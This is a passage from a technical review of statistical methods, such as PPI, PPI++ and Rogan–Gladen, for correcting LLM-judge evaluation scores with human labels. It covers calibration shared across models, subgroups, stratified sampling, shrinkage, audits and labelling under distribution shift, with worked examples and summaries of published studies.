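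| Law, Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to +0.103) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 (−0.177 to +0.011) | +0.010 (−0.076 to +0.096) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to +0.133) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 (−0.046 to +0.108) | +0.055 (−0.039 to +0.148) |

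In all eight comparisons, the estimate from shared calibration was further from the true gap than the raw gap was. Dividing the raw gap by the judge's J for Qwen reproduces every shared estimate to within about 0.01. Dividing by J can only correct a raw gap that is a shrunken version of the true gap, and none of the raw gaps clearly was. The shared intervals contained the true gap in only two of the eight comparisons, the same as for the raw scores.

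The worst failure was in biology, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen. Shared calibration put it 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points behind with Gemma 4 as the judge. Both intervals are well below zero. The judges' J was much lower for Gemma 3 (0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53), so labels on Qwen's answers gave a poor estimate of the judges' errors on Gemma 3.

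Model-specific PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but by about 14 points instead of the true gap of 5. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality, but most of it seems to be due to chance in which questions were labelled. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 was right on about 81% of the 239 labelled questions and Qwen on about 68%, a gap of 13 points in the labels alone. Because the judges were so weak, PPI++ relied heavily on those labels, which would also explain why the two judges gave nearly the same overestimate. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but left both estimates above 13 points, and neither interval then contained the true gap.

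In mathematics, the models were practically tied, but shared calibration reported a significant lead for Qwen with both judges. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 66.8%, when the true figure was 73.8%. By Fiedler's formula, about 5 points of this 7-point error come from the difference in the judge's error rates between the models. Fiedler attributes the rest to noise in the labelled sample. Model-specific PPI++ estimated the gap between the models to within about 0.01 of the true value for both judges.

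PPI++ wasn't always the most accurate method. On engineering questions with Gemma 4 as the judge, the raw gap happened to be right, and PPI++ overstated the gap by about 4 points. But the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap in seven of the eight comparisons and were narrower than the shared intervals in five. The developer could therefore divide the labels between two models without generally losing precision. Sharing would be more tempting with ten models, because each would get only a tenth of the labels.

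Even with a model's own labels, Rogan–Gladen remains unreliable when J is small. With twice as many labels in total, its intervals contained the true gap in every comparison, but the interval for biology with Mistral Large as judge ran from −0.64 to +0.53. In law, the same judge had a J of only 0.14 for Gemma 3, and Rogan–Gladen estimated that model's accuracy at 2% when it was 33%. Model-specific PPI++ estimated it at 37%.

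These results come from two small models and two judges. The eight comparisons are not independent, because both judges scored the same answers and the methods used the same labelled questions. Fiedler chose the two models because their accuracies were similar, which makes a wrong ranking more likely than for a random pair. The judges' error rates might also have differed less between the models if the labels had come from people instead of an answer key. The study shows that shared calibration can fail badly on real answers, but not how often it would fail with current models and human labels.

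### Checking whether labels can be shared

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's J for each model before sharing labels, and reporting ΔJ with a confidence interval. Fiedler treats an interval far from zero, which both judges had in biology, as a strong warning. The other six intervals included zero, but shared calibration still excluded the true gap in four of those comparisons, so Fiedler does not treat an interval that includes zero as proof that sharing is safe.

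One reason is that ΔJ combines the differences in sensitivity and specificity, which can offset each other. In engineering, Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma 3. These differences partly offset each other in ΔJ, which was −0.10 with an interval from −0.25 to +0.04. But both made the judge more lenient towards Gemma 3, so they added together in the bias formula. Shared calibration estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 61%, but its true accuracy was 39%.

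Self-preference could produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percentage points more of its own answers than of a rival's, whether the answers are correct or not. Its sensitivity is 0.1 higher on its own answers and its specificity is 0.1 lower, so ΔJ is zero. If J is 0.6, correcting the judge's own score with labels for the rival's answers would still overstate the judge's accuracy by 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percentage points.

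Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem, and Fiedler recommends reporting both. It would also have shown a difference in mathematics. Mistral Large accepted 88.7% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 94.7% of Qwen's, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. The interval for ΔJ included zero because ΔJ also includes the difference in specificity, which was much less certain.

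Small calibration sets may miss a harmful difference. In the example where B's specificity is 0.5 and A's is 0.7, ΔJ has magnitude 0.2. With 200 labels on each model, its 95% interval would extend about 0.18 on either side of the estimate. The interval would exclude zero in only about 60% of repeated studies, even though the difference is large enough to rank the worse model first.

Confirming that the rates are close enough can take more labels than calibrating each model separately. When the rates were equal in the example, 200 shared labels were enough to measure the gap to within 0.03. A difference of 0.045 in specificity would add a bias of that size. To measure the difference that precisely, people would need to find about 800 incorrect answers from each model, which means labelling roughly 2,700 of A's answers and 2,000 of B's. Without sharing, about 1,300 labels on each model would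 have been enough to measure the gap to within 0.03.

Fiedler suggests that a developer who has established stability for a judge and a set of models can share labels in later evaluations. This could make the initial check worthwhile if the developer often compares the same models and the judge's error rates remain similar on new questions. Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3 was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, so a developer who checked only one subject would have learned little about the other.

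## Labels for subgroups, and ways to need fewer labels

Model-specific calibration corrects a model's average score, but the judge may still overrate some of that model's answers and underrate others. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions in English and Hindi. Its true accuracy is 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Hindi, but the judge's bias is −0.10 in English and +0.10 in Hindi, so the scores are 0.70 and 0.80. The overall score of 0.75 is still correct because the two errors cancel. A developer who labels a random sample from both languages will find a mean residual near zero and leave the scores alone. Anyone who then compares the languages will wrongly conclude that the model is better in Hindi. More labels of the same kind won't help, because they only make the estimate of the average error more precise.

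Averaging over topics or answer types can hide errors in the same way. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, described earlier, includes a partial example. With Mistral Large as the judge and an answer key as the truth, the error in the measured gap was −0.175 in biology, −0.049 in mathematics, −0.001 in law and +0.081 in engineering. The four errors average only −0.036. Correcting every subject by that average would leave an error of −0.139 in biology and increase the error in engineering to +0.117.

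A judge can also track differences between subgroups well. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, had GPT-5 nano predict the satisfaction ratings that 1,500 people gave to 68,371 answers. They sorted the answers into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings, but the groups' average predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ratings. But a correlation isn't affected by an error that is the same for every group, and part of the 0.93 may come from the judge's ability to tell strong models from weak ones. None of the studies described here measures judge bias separately for each language, so the English and Hindi figures are hypothetical.

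### Which claims need labels in each subgroup

Labels on a random sample of a model's answers are enough to estimate its average over all its questions, because the sample contains the subgroups in roughly the right proportions. Claims about specific languages require labels in each language concerned, whether the claim is that a model does equally well in every language or that one model beats another in Hindi. Separate estimates for each language are also necessary if the mix of languages changes, because errors that cancelled in the old mix may not cancel in the new one.

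The number of labels needed for a 95% interval is about

labels = (1.96 × standard deviation of the residuals / half-width)²

if the judge has scored so many answers that only the labels contribute uncertainty. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 16% of answers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. A half-width of 0.05 then takes (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.05)², or about 246 labels.

| Estimate, each to within 0.05 | Labels |
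|---|---|
| One model's overall accuracy | 246 |
| Ten models' overall accuracy | 2,460 |
| One model's accuracy in each of five subgroups | 1,230 |
| Ten models' accuracy in each of five subgroups | 12,300 |
| The gap between two models in one subgroup | 984 |

Estimating the gap between two models takes twice as many labels as estimating both accuracies separately, because the uncertainty in the gap combines the uncertainty in both accuracies. If a developer spreads 246 labels evenly over five subgroups, each gets about 49, and the half-width in each is 0.11. That is too wide to reliably detect the 0.10 errors in the English and Hindi example.

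These figures are for PPI. Using PPI++ would reduce the 12,300 labels to about 10,100, and working without a judge would raise them to about 16,100. Rogan–Gladen would need about 540 labels per estimate, compared with 246 for PPI. In a planning example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide, but the example is unusually favourable. The judge's average score of 0.3 and specificity of 0.7 imply a true accuracy of zero, so the interval extends only upward from zero.

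Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If a model is right only 30% of the time, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, so labels on incorrect answers reduce it more. With the example's error rates, the best split takes 720 labels and an equal split takes about 950. A plain random sample would do almost as well as the best split, with about 740 labels, because 70% of its answers would be incorrect. A developer also can't select incorrect answers to label without already knowing which ones are incorrect.

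### The limit on what a judge can save

A better judge would reduce these totals, but often by less than a factor of two. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, compared the variance of an estimate from human labels alone with the variance of one that also uses judge scores. The ratio shows how many times more human labels a developer would need without the judge, and it can't exceed

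1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. PPI++ reaches this limit when judge scores are unlimited. For yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen answers, Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better with the same data.

They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model and agrees with people at least half the time. In that case, even a million judge scores help no more than doubling the number of human labels. For example, suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes on the same 100. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Here ρ² is 0.44, so adding the judge's scores helps as much as having 1.8 times as many human labels.

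If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI++ rises to 2/ε. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 16% of answers and the model on 30%, which gives a limit of 3.75. The actual ratio is only 1.6, so a judge may save far fewer labels than the limit allows.

A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts a random 90% of its answers, the judge agrees with people on 82% of answers and has no bias on this model. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, so the developer needs as many labels as without the judge.

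Dorner and colleagues also estimated the largest possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, they marked each model's answers against those of a judge model. The ratio stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts supplied the labels, the ratio for GPT-4's verdicts came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the ratio somewhat. It slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate.

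These models are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge. The limit of two depends on whether judging an answer is easier than producing it. A judge with a reference solution, for instance, could make far fewer mistakes than the model it is judging, and then the limit wouldn't apply.

The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample and that the developer estimates the judge's error on each model separately. A developer can therefore try to reduce the number of labels further by choosing which answers to label, or by assuming that the judge's errors on different models or subgroups are related.

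### Choosing which answers people label

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the questions into groups, called strata, before anyone labels an answer. People label a random sample from each stratum. The developer applies PPI++ to each stratum with a separate weight λ and averages the results in proportion to each stratum's share of the questions. The separate weights let the developer, for example, rely on the judge for factual questions and mostly ignore it for requests for advice.

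The method makes no assumption about the judge's errors. The developer must know each stratum's share and sample at random within it. The interval is valid only if every stratum has a reasonable number of labels. Fisch and colleagues proved that, in large samples, their estimate of an average has no more variance than the ordinary PPI++ estimate.

Differences in bias between strata contribute little to this gain. A bias of +0.10 in one half of the questions and −0.10 in the other would account for only 0.01 of the residual variance of 0.16. Removing that 0.01 would lower the number of labels needed from 246 to about 231.

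A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by concentrating them where the judge's errors vary most. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one half of the questions and 0.6 in the other. With equal numbers of labels in each half, an overall half-width of 0.05 requires about 307 labels. The best division puts three quarters of the labels in the more variable half and requires 246. But if the developer guesses wrong and puts three quarters in the less variable half, 246 labels give a half-width of 0.076, compared with 0.056 for an equal division.

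Neither division greatly reduces the number of labels needed for subgroup claims. With the best one, the half-width in the harder half is still 0.087. Stratified sampling ensures that every subgroup has some labels, but each subgroup estimate still needs enough labels of its own.

The developer can also use the judge's score to define the strata. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sort answers into bins by score, have people label the same proportion of each bin, and weight each bin's average label by the bin's size. The judge affects only which answers people label, so the estimate stays unbiased however poor the judge is. With a yes-or-no judge, the two bins are the accepted and the rejected answers. In the running example, this takes about 202 labels, the same number as PPI++.

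Liu and colleagues tested how much a PPI-style correction adds once the answers are in ten bins. They used three sets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems, and labelled a quarter of each set. In their main tests, even the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%, because answers in the same bin have nearly the same judge score, so the scores can explain little more after binning.

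Unequal numbers of labels per bin sometimes helped more. But when a judge was confident about answers on which the human verdicts varied, using its confidence to save labels made the estimate worse. Liu and colleagues also tried using a first round of labels to learn how best to divide labels among the bins, then cautiously adjusting that division towards one based on scores alone. This gave a smaller error than using the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems. On the preference data, it beat the comparable score-based method in only one of eight tests.

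With this two-round method, nominal 95% confidence intervals on the question-answering data contained the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time. This is partly because the first-round labels influence which answers people label next and are then used again in the final estimate. Smaller errors for individual systems also didn't always make it easier to pick the best system. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and a plain weighted average of the human labels.

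*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. A stratified version allows these rates to vary between kinds of answer.

### Borrowing strength from other models and subgroups

Ten models and five subgroups make fifty combinations, and a developer may not want to treat them as fifty unrelated problems. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, moves each combination's estimate towards a value predicted from the others:

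shrunk estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × predicted value, where w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the combination's own estimate, and σ² measures how far true values typically lie from their predictions. With few labels, d is large and the estimate moves most of the way to the prediction. As labels accumulate, w approaches 1 and the prediction has less and less effect. A developer can apply the same formula to the judge's bias, where w = 0 amounts to shared calibration and w = 1 to model-specific calibration.

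Suppose each combination has 50 labels and residuals with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then d is 0.0032. If true accuracies differ from their predictions by about 0.03, w is 0.22. Shrinkage then reduces the typical error from 0.057 to 0.027, which would otherwise take about 230 labels per combination. In total, the developer needs 2,500 labels instead of more than 11,000.

The saving depends on the combinations being as similar as σ suggests. If a combination has a true accuracy of 0.60 and a predicted accuracy of 0.70, its shrunk estimate will average 0.68. An estimate from its own 50 labels alone would average 0.60, but with more noise. Shrinkage therefore does worst on unusual combinations, such as a new model whose answers mislead the judge in a new way, and a developer may most need to find those.

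Kawano and colleagues first correct each group's average with a method closely related to PPI++, then shrink it towards a prediction based on the judge's average score for the group. They tested this on the 63 groups described above. In each of 100 trials, they drew labels for 10% of the answers, or about 108 per group. The typical errors, on a scale of 1 to 100, were as follows.

| Method | Typical error (points) |
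|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.51 |
| Correction with judge scores, no shrinkage | 2.42 |
| Shrinkage, using the judge | 2.25 |
| Shrinkage by model and conversation type, using the judge | 1.94 |
| Shrinkage, using the judge and features of the conversation | 1.53 |

The judge alone barely improved on the human labels. Adding features such as answer length to the predictions produced the largest gain. In one sample, the intervals narrowed from about 15 points to 7 for the quarter of groups with the least precise human estimates.

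Pulling every group's estimate towards the same average may achieve little. Kawano and colleagues found this when they estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task, with answer keys as the truth and about 27 labels per type. To improve the estimates, they needed good predictions for each type, such as the share of earlier models that had answered its questions correctly. With these predictions and the tasks grouped by benchmark, the typical error fell from 0.082 to 0.059. Coverage for the methods averaged between 93% and 95% across all task types, but it could be much lower for a single unusual type.

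A developer can decide whether to shrink the estimates by setting aside a fifth of the labels at a time and comparing them with estimates made from the rest. Kawano and colleagues add a correction for noise in the labels, because the check otherwise greatly overstates the error. Using one sample of the conversation data, their check ranked seven candidate methods correctly. It averages over all groups and gives large ones more weight, so it can't show that the estimate for one small group is sound.

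Shrinkage can't replace labels altogether, because if people label no Hindi answers, the estimate for Hindi is just the prediction. Tuning the prior assumptions to the judge's verdicts can't replace labels either, as Xu and colleagues point out for length corrections.

### Auditing a shared correction

An audit uses a few labels to check whether a correction learned on one model also works for another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes an audit for the conversion described earlier, which turns judge scores into predicted labels. The developer obtains labels for a random sample of the new model's answers, subtracts the predicted label from each actual one, and tests whether the average difference is zero. If it differs significantly from zero, the developer recalibrates with that model's own labels or declines to report an absolute score. Otherwise, the developer reuses the existing conversion.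 The paper recommends about 50 to 200 labels for each model.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five model configurations. The conversion came from answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The other four configurations were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that deliberately gave poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, not people, supplied the "oracle" scores treated as true. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap judge can predict a more expensive one from the same company, and any bias they share would go unnoticed.

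The three ordinary variants passed the audit. The deliberately unhelpful one failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the conversion scored its answers far too high. That variant still ranked last, so the error changed its reported score but not the order of the models.

These were fairly easy cases. All three variants that passed came from the same family as the model behind the conversion, and few developers would submit a deliberately unhelpful model. A separate experiment on programming problems, with automatic tests as the ground truth, is closer to ordinary use. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). *Causal Judge Evaluation* attributes this to self-preference, though a judge that misses its own mistakes would produce the same result.

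When GPT-5 scored only 5% of the answers, the full method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly, at about one fourteenth of the cost of scoring every answer with GPT-5. Across all sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 scores, it averaged 94%. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, which should be easy to rank. Accounting for answer length, one measurable difference between answer types, in the conversion raised the average from 92% to 94%.

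How small a shift an audit can find depends on the number of labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level,

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the residuals / √labels

With a standard deviation of 0.4, 100 labels detect a shift of about 0.11. The recommended range of 50 to 200 labels corresponds to shifts of about 0.16 to 0.08. Detecting a shift of 0.03 takes about 1,400 labels. The audit in *Causal Judge Evaluation* used a stricter significance level of 1.25% because it tested four configurations, and at that level the same shift takes about 2,000. (Residuals from graded scores may vary less. Halving their standard deviation would cut these numbers to a quarter.)

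An audit with 100 labels would easily catch a shift as large as 0.31, but a model with a true shift of 0.03 would pass about 88% of the time. An undetected shift of 0.03 could reverse a comparison between two models 0.02 apart, and confidence intervals computed after the model passes would not account for it.

The developer could instead add the measured mean residual to the model's score whether or not the audit finds a significant shift. This is PPI applied to the converted scores. With 100 labels, it gives an interval of about ±0.08, and reaching ±0.05 takes the same 246 labels as before. So the audit saves labels only if the developer assumes that a shift too small to detect is zero.

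An audit of the overall average would also pass the judge in the English and Hindi example, no matter how many labels people collected, because its errors cancel out. *Causal Judge Evaluation* acknowledges this problem and suggests checking residuals separately in ten bins. With 200 labels, each bin would have 20, enough to detect a shift of about 0.25.

Auditing all fifty combinations of model and subgroup, with 100 labels each, would take 5,000 labels. At the 5% level, two or three combinations would fail by chance even if the correction worked perfectly for all of them. A stricter level of 0.1% would limit the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but each audit would then detect a true shift of 0.10 only about a fifth of the time.

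## How a mismatch between labelled and unlabelled items breaks confidence intervals

Correcting a model's score with human labels on its own answers can still give a wrong result if the labelled answers are not a random sample of that model's answers. A 95% interval around the corrected score may then contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a difference between the labelled and unlabelled sets in their mix of prompts or answers. The labelled set might contain fewer long answers or more mathematics questions, although people and the judge would rate any given answer the same way in both sets.

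Label shift is a difference in the share of correct answers between the labelled and unlabelled sets. In its pure form, the correct answers in the two sets are alike, and so are the incorrect ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are then the same in both sets.

The judge's error can also change even when the answers are similar. An update might make the judge more lenient towards the same answers, or the people who label new answers might apply a stricter standard than those who labelled the old ones.

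Ordinary labelling practices cause all three. Developers often send people the hard or disputed answers, because labelling easy ones seems wasteful. Volunteers choose questions that interest them. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) gives the example of a social media company that labels comments only from certain accounts, such as those with many followers. Old labels may no longer represent new batches of answers, which can differ in accuracy from the labelled ones. A provider may also update a model without notice, which changes the errors if the model is the judge, or the answers if it is the model being evaluated.

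### How far coverage falls

PPI corrects the judge's average score with the mean residual on the labelled answers, but the correct adjustment would be the mean residual on the unlabelled ones, which the developer can't observe. The estimate is therefore off by

δ = mean residual on labelled answers − mean residual on unlabelled answers

Suppose people accept 70% of a model's long answers and 70% of its short ones. The judge accepts 80% of the long answers and 70% of the short ones, so it overrates only the long answers, by 0.10. If 60% of the unlabelled answers are long, the judge's average score on them is 0.76, which is 0.06 too high. But if only 30% of the labelled answers are long, the judge's average error on those is 0.03. PPI gives 0.76 − 0.03 = 0.73, which is 0.03 above the true 0.70, so δ is 0.03.

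In repeated studies, the estimate varies around 0.73 instead of 0.70. Write se for its standard error, the typical size of that variation. A 95% interval contains the true value when the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, which happens with probability

coverage = Φ(1.96 − δ/se) − Φ(−1.96 − δ/se)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that is below z. With no mismatch, δ is zero and the formula gives 95%. The table shows the result for δ = 0.03, assuming that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the running example, and that judge scores are plentiful.

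| Human labels | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 88% |
| 200 | 0.028 | 81% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 15% |
| 6,400 | 0.005 | below 0.01% |

More labels from the wrong mix make coverage worse, because the interval shrinks around 0.73 instead of the true value, 0.70. The interval usually contains 0.70 with 100 labels because it is still wide, but almost never does with 6,400.

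Collecting more mismatched labels hardly improves the estimate either, because the error of 0.03 remains. A random sample of about 180 answers has a typical error of the same size, so 200 random labels give a better estimate than any number of labels from this calibration set.

A small mismatch does little harm. Coverage stays at about 90% or higher as long as δ is less than a third of the interval's half-width. That limit is about 0.018 with 200 labels but only 0.003 with 6,400.

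PPI++ would reduce the error in this example, because it relies less on the judge. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.6 × (0.76 − 0.73) = 0.718. The error falls only because people accept long and short answers equally often. If they accepted more of the long ones, the average human label would also be wrong for the unlabelled mix.

Like judge bias, δ cancels in a comparison of two models if it is the same for both. If only model A's labels are mismatched in this way, the developer will overstate A's lead by 0.03.

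### Which corrections still work

Lee and colleagues compared five ways of estimating accuracy when the calibration set and the test set differ. Each relies on a different quantity being the same in both sets:

- The raw judge score ignores the calibration set. It is right only if the judge's two kinds of error happen to offset each other.
- The average human label requires the same share of correct answers in both sets.
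- PPI requires the same mean residual.
- Conditional calibration replaces each verdict with the share of correct answers among labelled answers that got the same verdict. It requires those shares to be the same in both sets.
- Rogan–Gladen requires the same sensitivity and specificity.

They simulated pure label shift for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They set true accuracy to 0.50 on 1,000 test answers and varied it from 0.25 to 0.75 on 200 calibration answers. Averaged over 10,000 runs, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased across that range. They reported each estimator's bias in this test, but not the coverage of its confidence intervals.

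Their formulas give the expected estimates in the table's middle two columns. The last column adds a case they did not simulate, in which 80% of the answers the developer sends to people for labelling are ones the judge rejected. The true accuracy is 0.50 throughout.

| Estimator | 25% of labelled answers correct | 75% of labelled answers correct | 80% of labels on rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
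| Raw judge score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average human label | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PPI | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In both the first and last cases, only 25% of the labelled answers are correct, but different corrections work. Choosing which answers to label by the judge's verdict doesn't change how often an accepted or a rejected answer is correct, so conditional calibration works, but it does distort the measured error rates. Of 100 labelled answers, the judge rejected 80, of which 10 are correct, and accepted 20, of which 15 are correct. Sensitivity therefore appears to be 15/25 = 0.60 instead of 0.90, and specificity 70/75 = 0.93 instead of 0.70. With these rates, Rogan–Gladen estimates that every answer is correct.

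The right correction therefore depends on why the share of correct answers differs. Rogan–Gladen needs fixed error rates, which are plausible if a new batch has the same kinds of right and wrong answers in different proportions.

A judge's preference for style can violate this assumption. In the example with long answers, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 at any length but overrates long answers by accepting more of the wrong ones. Its specificity is then 0.77 on short answers and 0.43 on long ones. The average specificity is 0.67 on the labelled answers and 0.57 on the unlabelled ones, because more of the unlabelled answers are long. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.76 + 0.67 − 1) / 0.57, or about 0.75. This estimate is off by 0.05, compared with 0.03 for PPI, because dividing by J magnifies the mismatch.

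Real changes in accuracy often come with such differences. A harder batch of questions lowers the share of correct answers, and the wrong answers may also contain more mistakes that the judge can't recognise.

### Weights from known labelling probabilities

A developer can label some kinds of answer more often than others and still get a valid estimate by setting each answer's probability of selection in advance and recording it. The estimate then weights each labelled answer in proportion to 1 divided by that probability.

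Suppose 6,000 of a model's 10,000 answers are long and 4,000 are short, and people label a random 1% of the long ones and 3.5% of the short ones. That gives 60 long and 140 short answers, so 30% of the labelled answers are long, as before. Each labelled long answer stands for 100 answers, and each short one for about 29. The weighted mean residual is

(60 × 100 × −0.10 + 140 × 28.6 × 0) / 10,000 = −0.06

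and the corrected estimate is 0.76 − 0.06 = 0.70, which is right.

The same method corrects the estimate in the example where 80% of the labels went to rejected answers. The judge accepted 60% of all answers but only 20% of the labelled ones, so each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each rejected answer a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In 100 labelled answers, the five wrongly accepted ones contribute −15 to the weighted sum of residuals and the ten wrongly rejected ones contribute +5. The weighted mean residual is (−15 + 5)/100 = −0.10, and the PPI estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

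Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few answers get large weights. In the example with long answers, the 200 weighted labels give about as much precision as 140 equally weighted ones, if the residuals have the same variance for both lengths. Weighting increases the half-width of the interval from 0.055 to 0.066 and raises its coverage from 81% to 95%.

Zou and colleagues combine these weights with a multiplier like the λ in PPI++, so that in large samples their estimate is never less precise than one from weighted human labels alone. They call the method generalized PPI because it also works for measures other than averages, such as sensitivity. They show that PPI belongs to a family of methods that statisticians have developed since the 1990s for studies with missing data. In PPI, the missing data are the labels of the unlabelled answers.

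The right weights depend on whether the developer wants to estimate accuracy on all answers or only on the unlabelled ones. If an answer has probability π of being labelled, its weight is 1/π in the first case and (1 − π)/π in the second. When people label 1% of the long answers, these weights are 100 and 99, so the choice hardly matters. It matters more when people label a large share. At π = 0.25 the weights are 4 and 3, and at π = 0.5 they are 2 and 1.

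In Zou and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on these weights had close to their stated coverage, even when the predictions were random noise. The data were synthetic, with no LLM judge. The test was also fairly easy, because each set had 50,000 items and each item had between a 20% and an 80% chance of being labelled, so no item counted more than four times as much as another. A developer with 200 labels and very unequal labelling probabilities might see worse coverage.

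### Weights estimated from the data

When nobody recorded how the labelled answers were chosen, the developer can estimate weights by comparing the two sets. The weight for an answer with features x, such as its length and topic, is the density ratio

w(x) = how common x is among unlabelled answers / how common x is among labelled answers

In the example, this ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for long answers and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for short ones. The two ratios are proportional to the weights from known probabilities, so the estimate is again 0.70.

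When there are many features, a developer can train a classifier to tell labelled answers from unlabelled ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, it should give a long answer a two-thirds chance of being unlabelled, which is odds of 2 to 1 and so gives the weight of 2. Training requires only the answers and a record of which set each came from, not human verdicts.

These weights can be wrong, for instance if the classifier misses a relevant feature. A doubly robust estimator reduces the damage by also predicting the human label:

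estimate = mean predicted label on unlabelled answers + mean of w × (human label − predicted label) on labelled answers

Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, give the identity behind this approach. Apart from sampling noise,

error of the estimate = average over labelled answers of (correct weight − weight used) × (predicted label − correct prediction)

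The error is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right. Plain PPI is the special case that uses the judge's score as the prediction and gives every answer a weight of 1. For long answers, which make up 30% of the labelled set, that weight is too low by 1 and the prediction is too high by 0.10. Short answers add no error because their predictions are right, so the total error is 0.3 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.03, which equals δ.

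The remaining error can be very small even if the weights and the regression are both only roughly right. Suppose the weight for long answers is 1.8 instead of 2, and a regression on length has reduced the judge's overrating from 0.10 to 0.02. The error is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.001. To keep the intervals valid, Shi and colleagues use cross-fitting, in which each labelled answer gets its prediction from a regression fitted without that answer.

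They tested a harder version of the problem, in which human labels came from one source, cheap labels came from another, and the population of interest had no labels at all. They wanted to know how well a model trained on the cheap labels would predict human ones. In simulations with 4,000 human labels, 95% intervals from their full method had coverage of 92.6% to 95.6%, compared with only 10.0% to 29.6% for intervals from uncorrected predictions. That low coverage came mainly from standard errors that ignored the uncertainty in the fitted predictions, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the shift itself.

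Results on real data were mixed. Shi and colleagues used early Chatbot Arena votes as human labels and estimated performance on later conversations, whose votes they hid. They measured AUC, the probability that the trained model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The full method gave 0.848, with an interval from 0.814 to 0.881, and the uncorrected estimate was 0.797. The hidden votes gave about 0.81, closer to the uncorrected estimate. They caution that the hidden votes measure the performance of the fitted model, while their method estimates that of an idealised version, so comparing the two can't show whether the interval was right.

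The correction did better on census data, where Gemini 3.5 Flash predicted people's incomes. It gave an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.707 without correction and 0.855 once the true incomes were revealed. Shi and colleagues had created the shift by sampling people according to age, so they knew which feature to include.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses LLM judges directly, with a doubly robust method for judges that take on imperfect human personas.

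### What weights cannot fix

Weighting cannot correct the estimate if people labelled no answers of a certain type. In the example, suppose every labelled answer is short. The labels show that 70% of short answers are correct, but they provide no information about the 60% of answers that are long. True accuracy could be anywhere from 0.28, if every long answer is wrong, to 0.88, if every long answer is right. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the judge's error on long answers.

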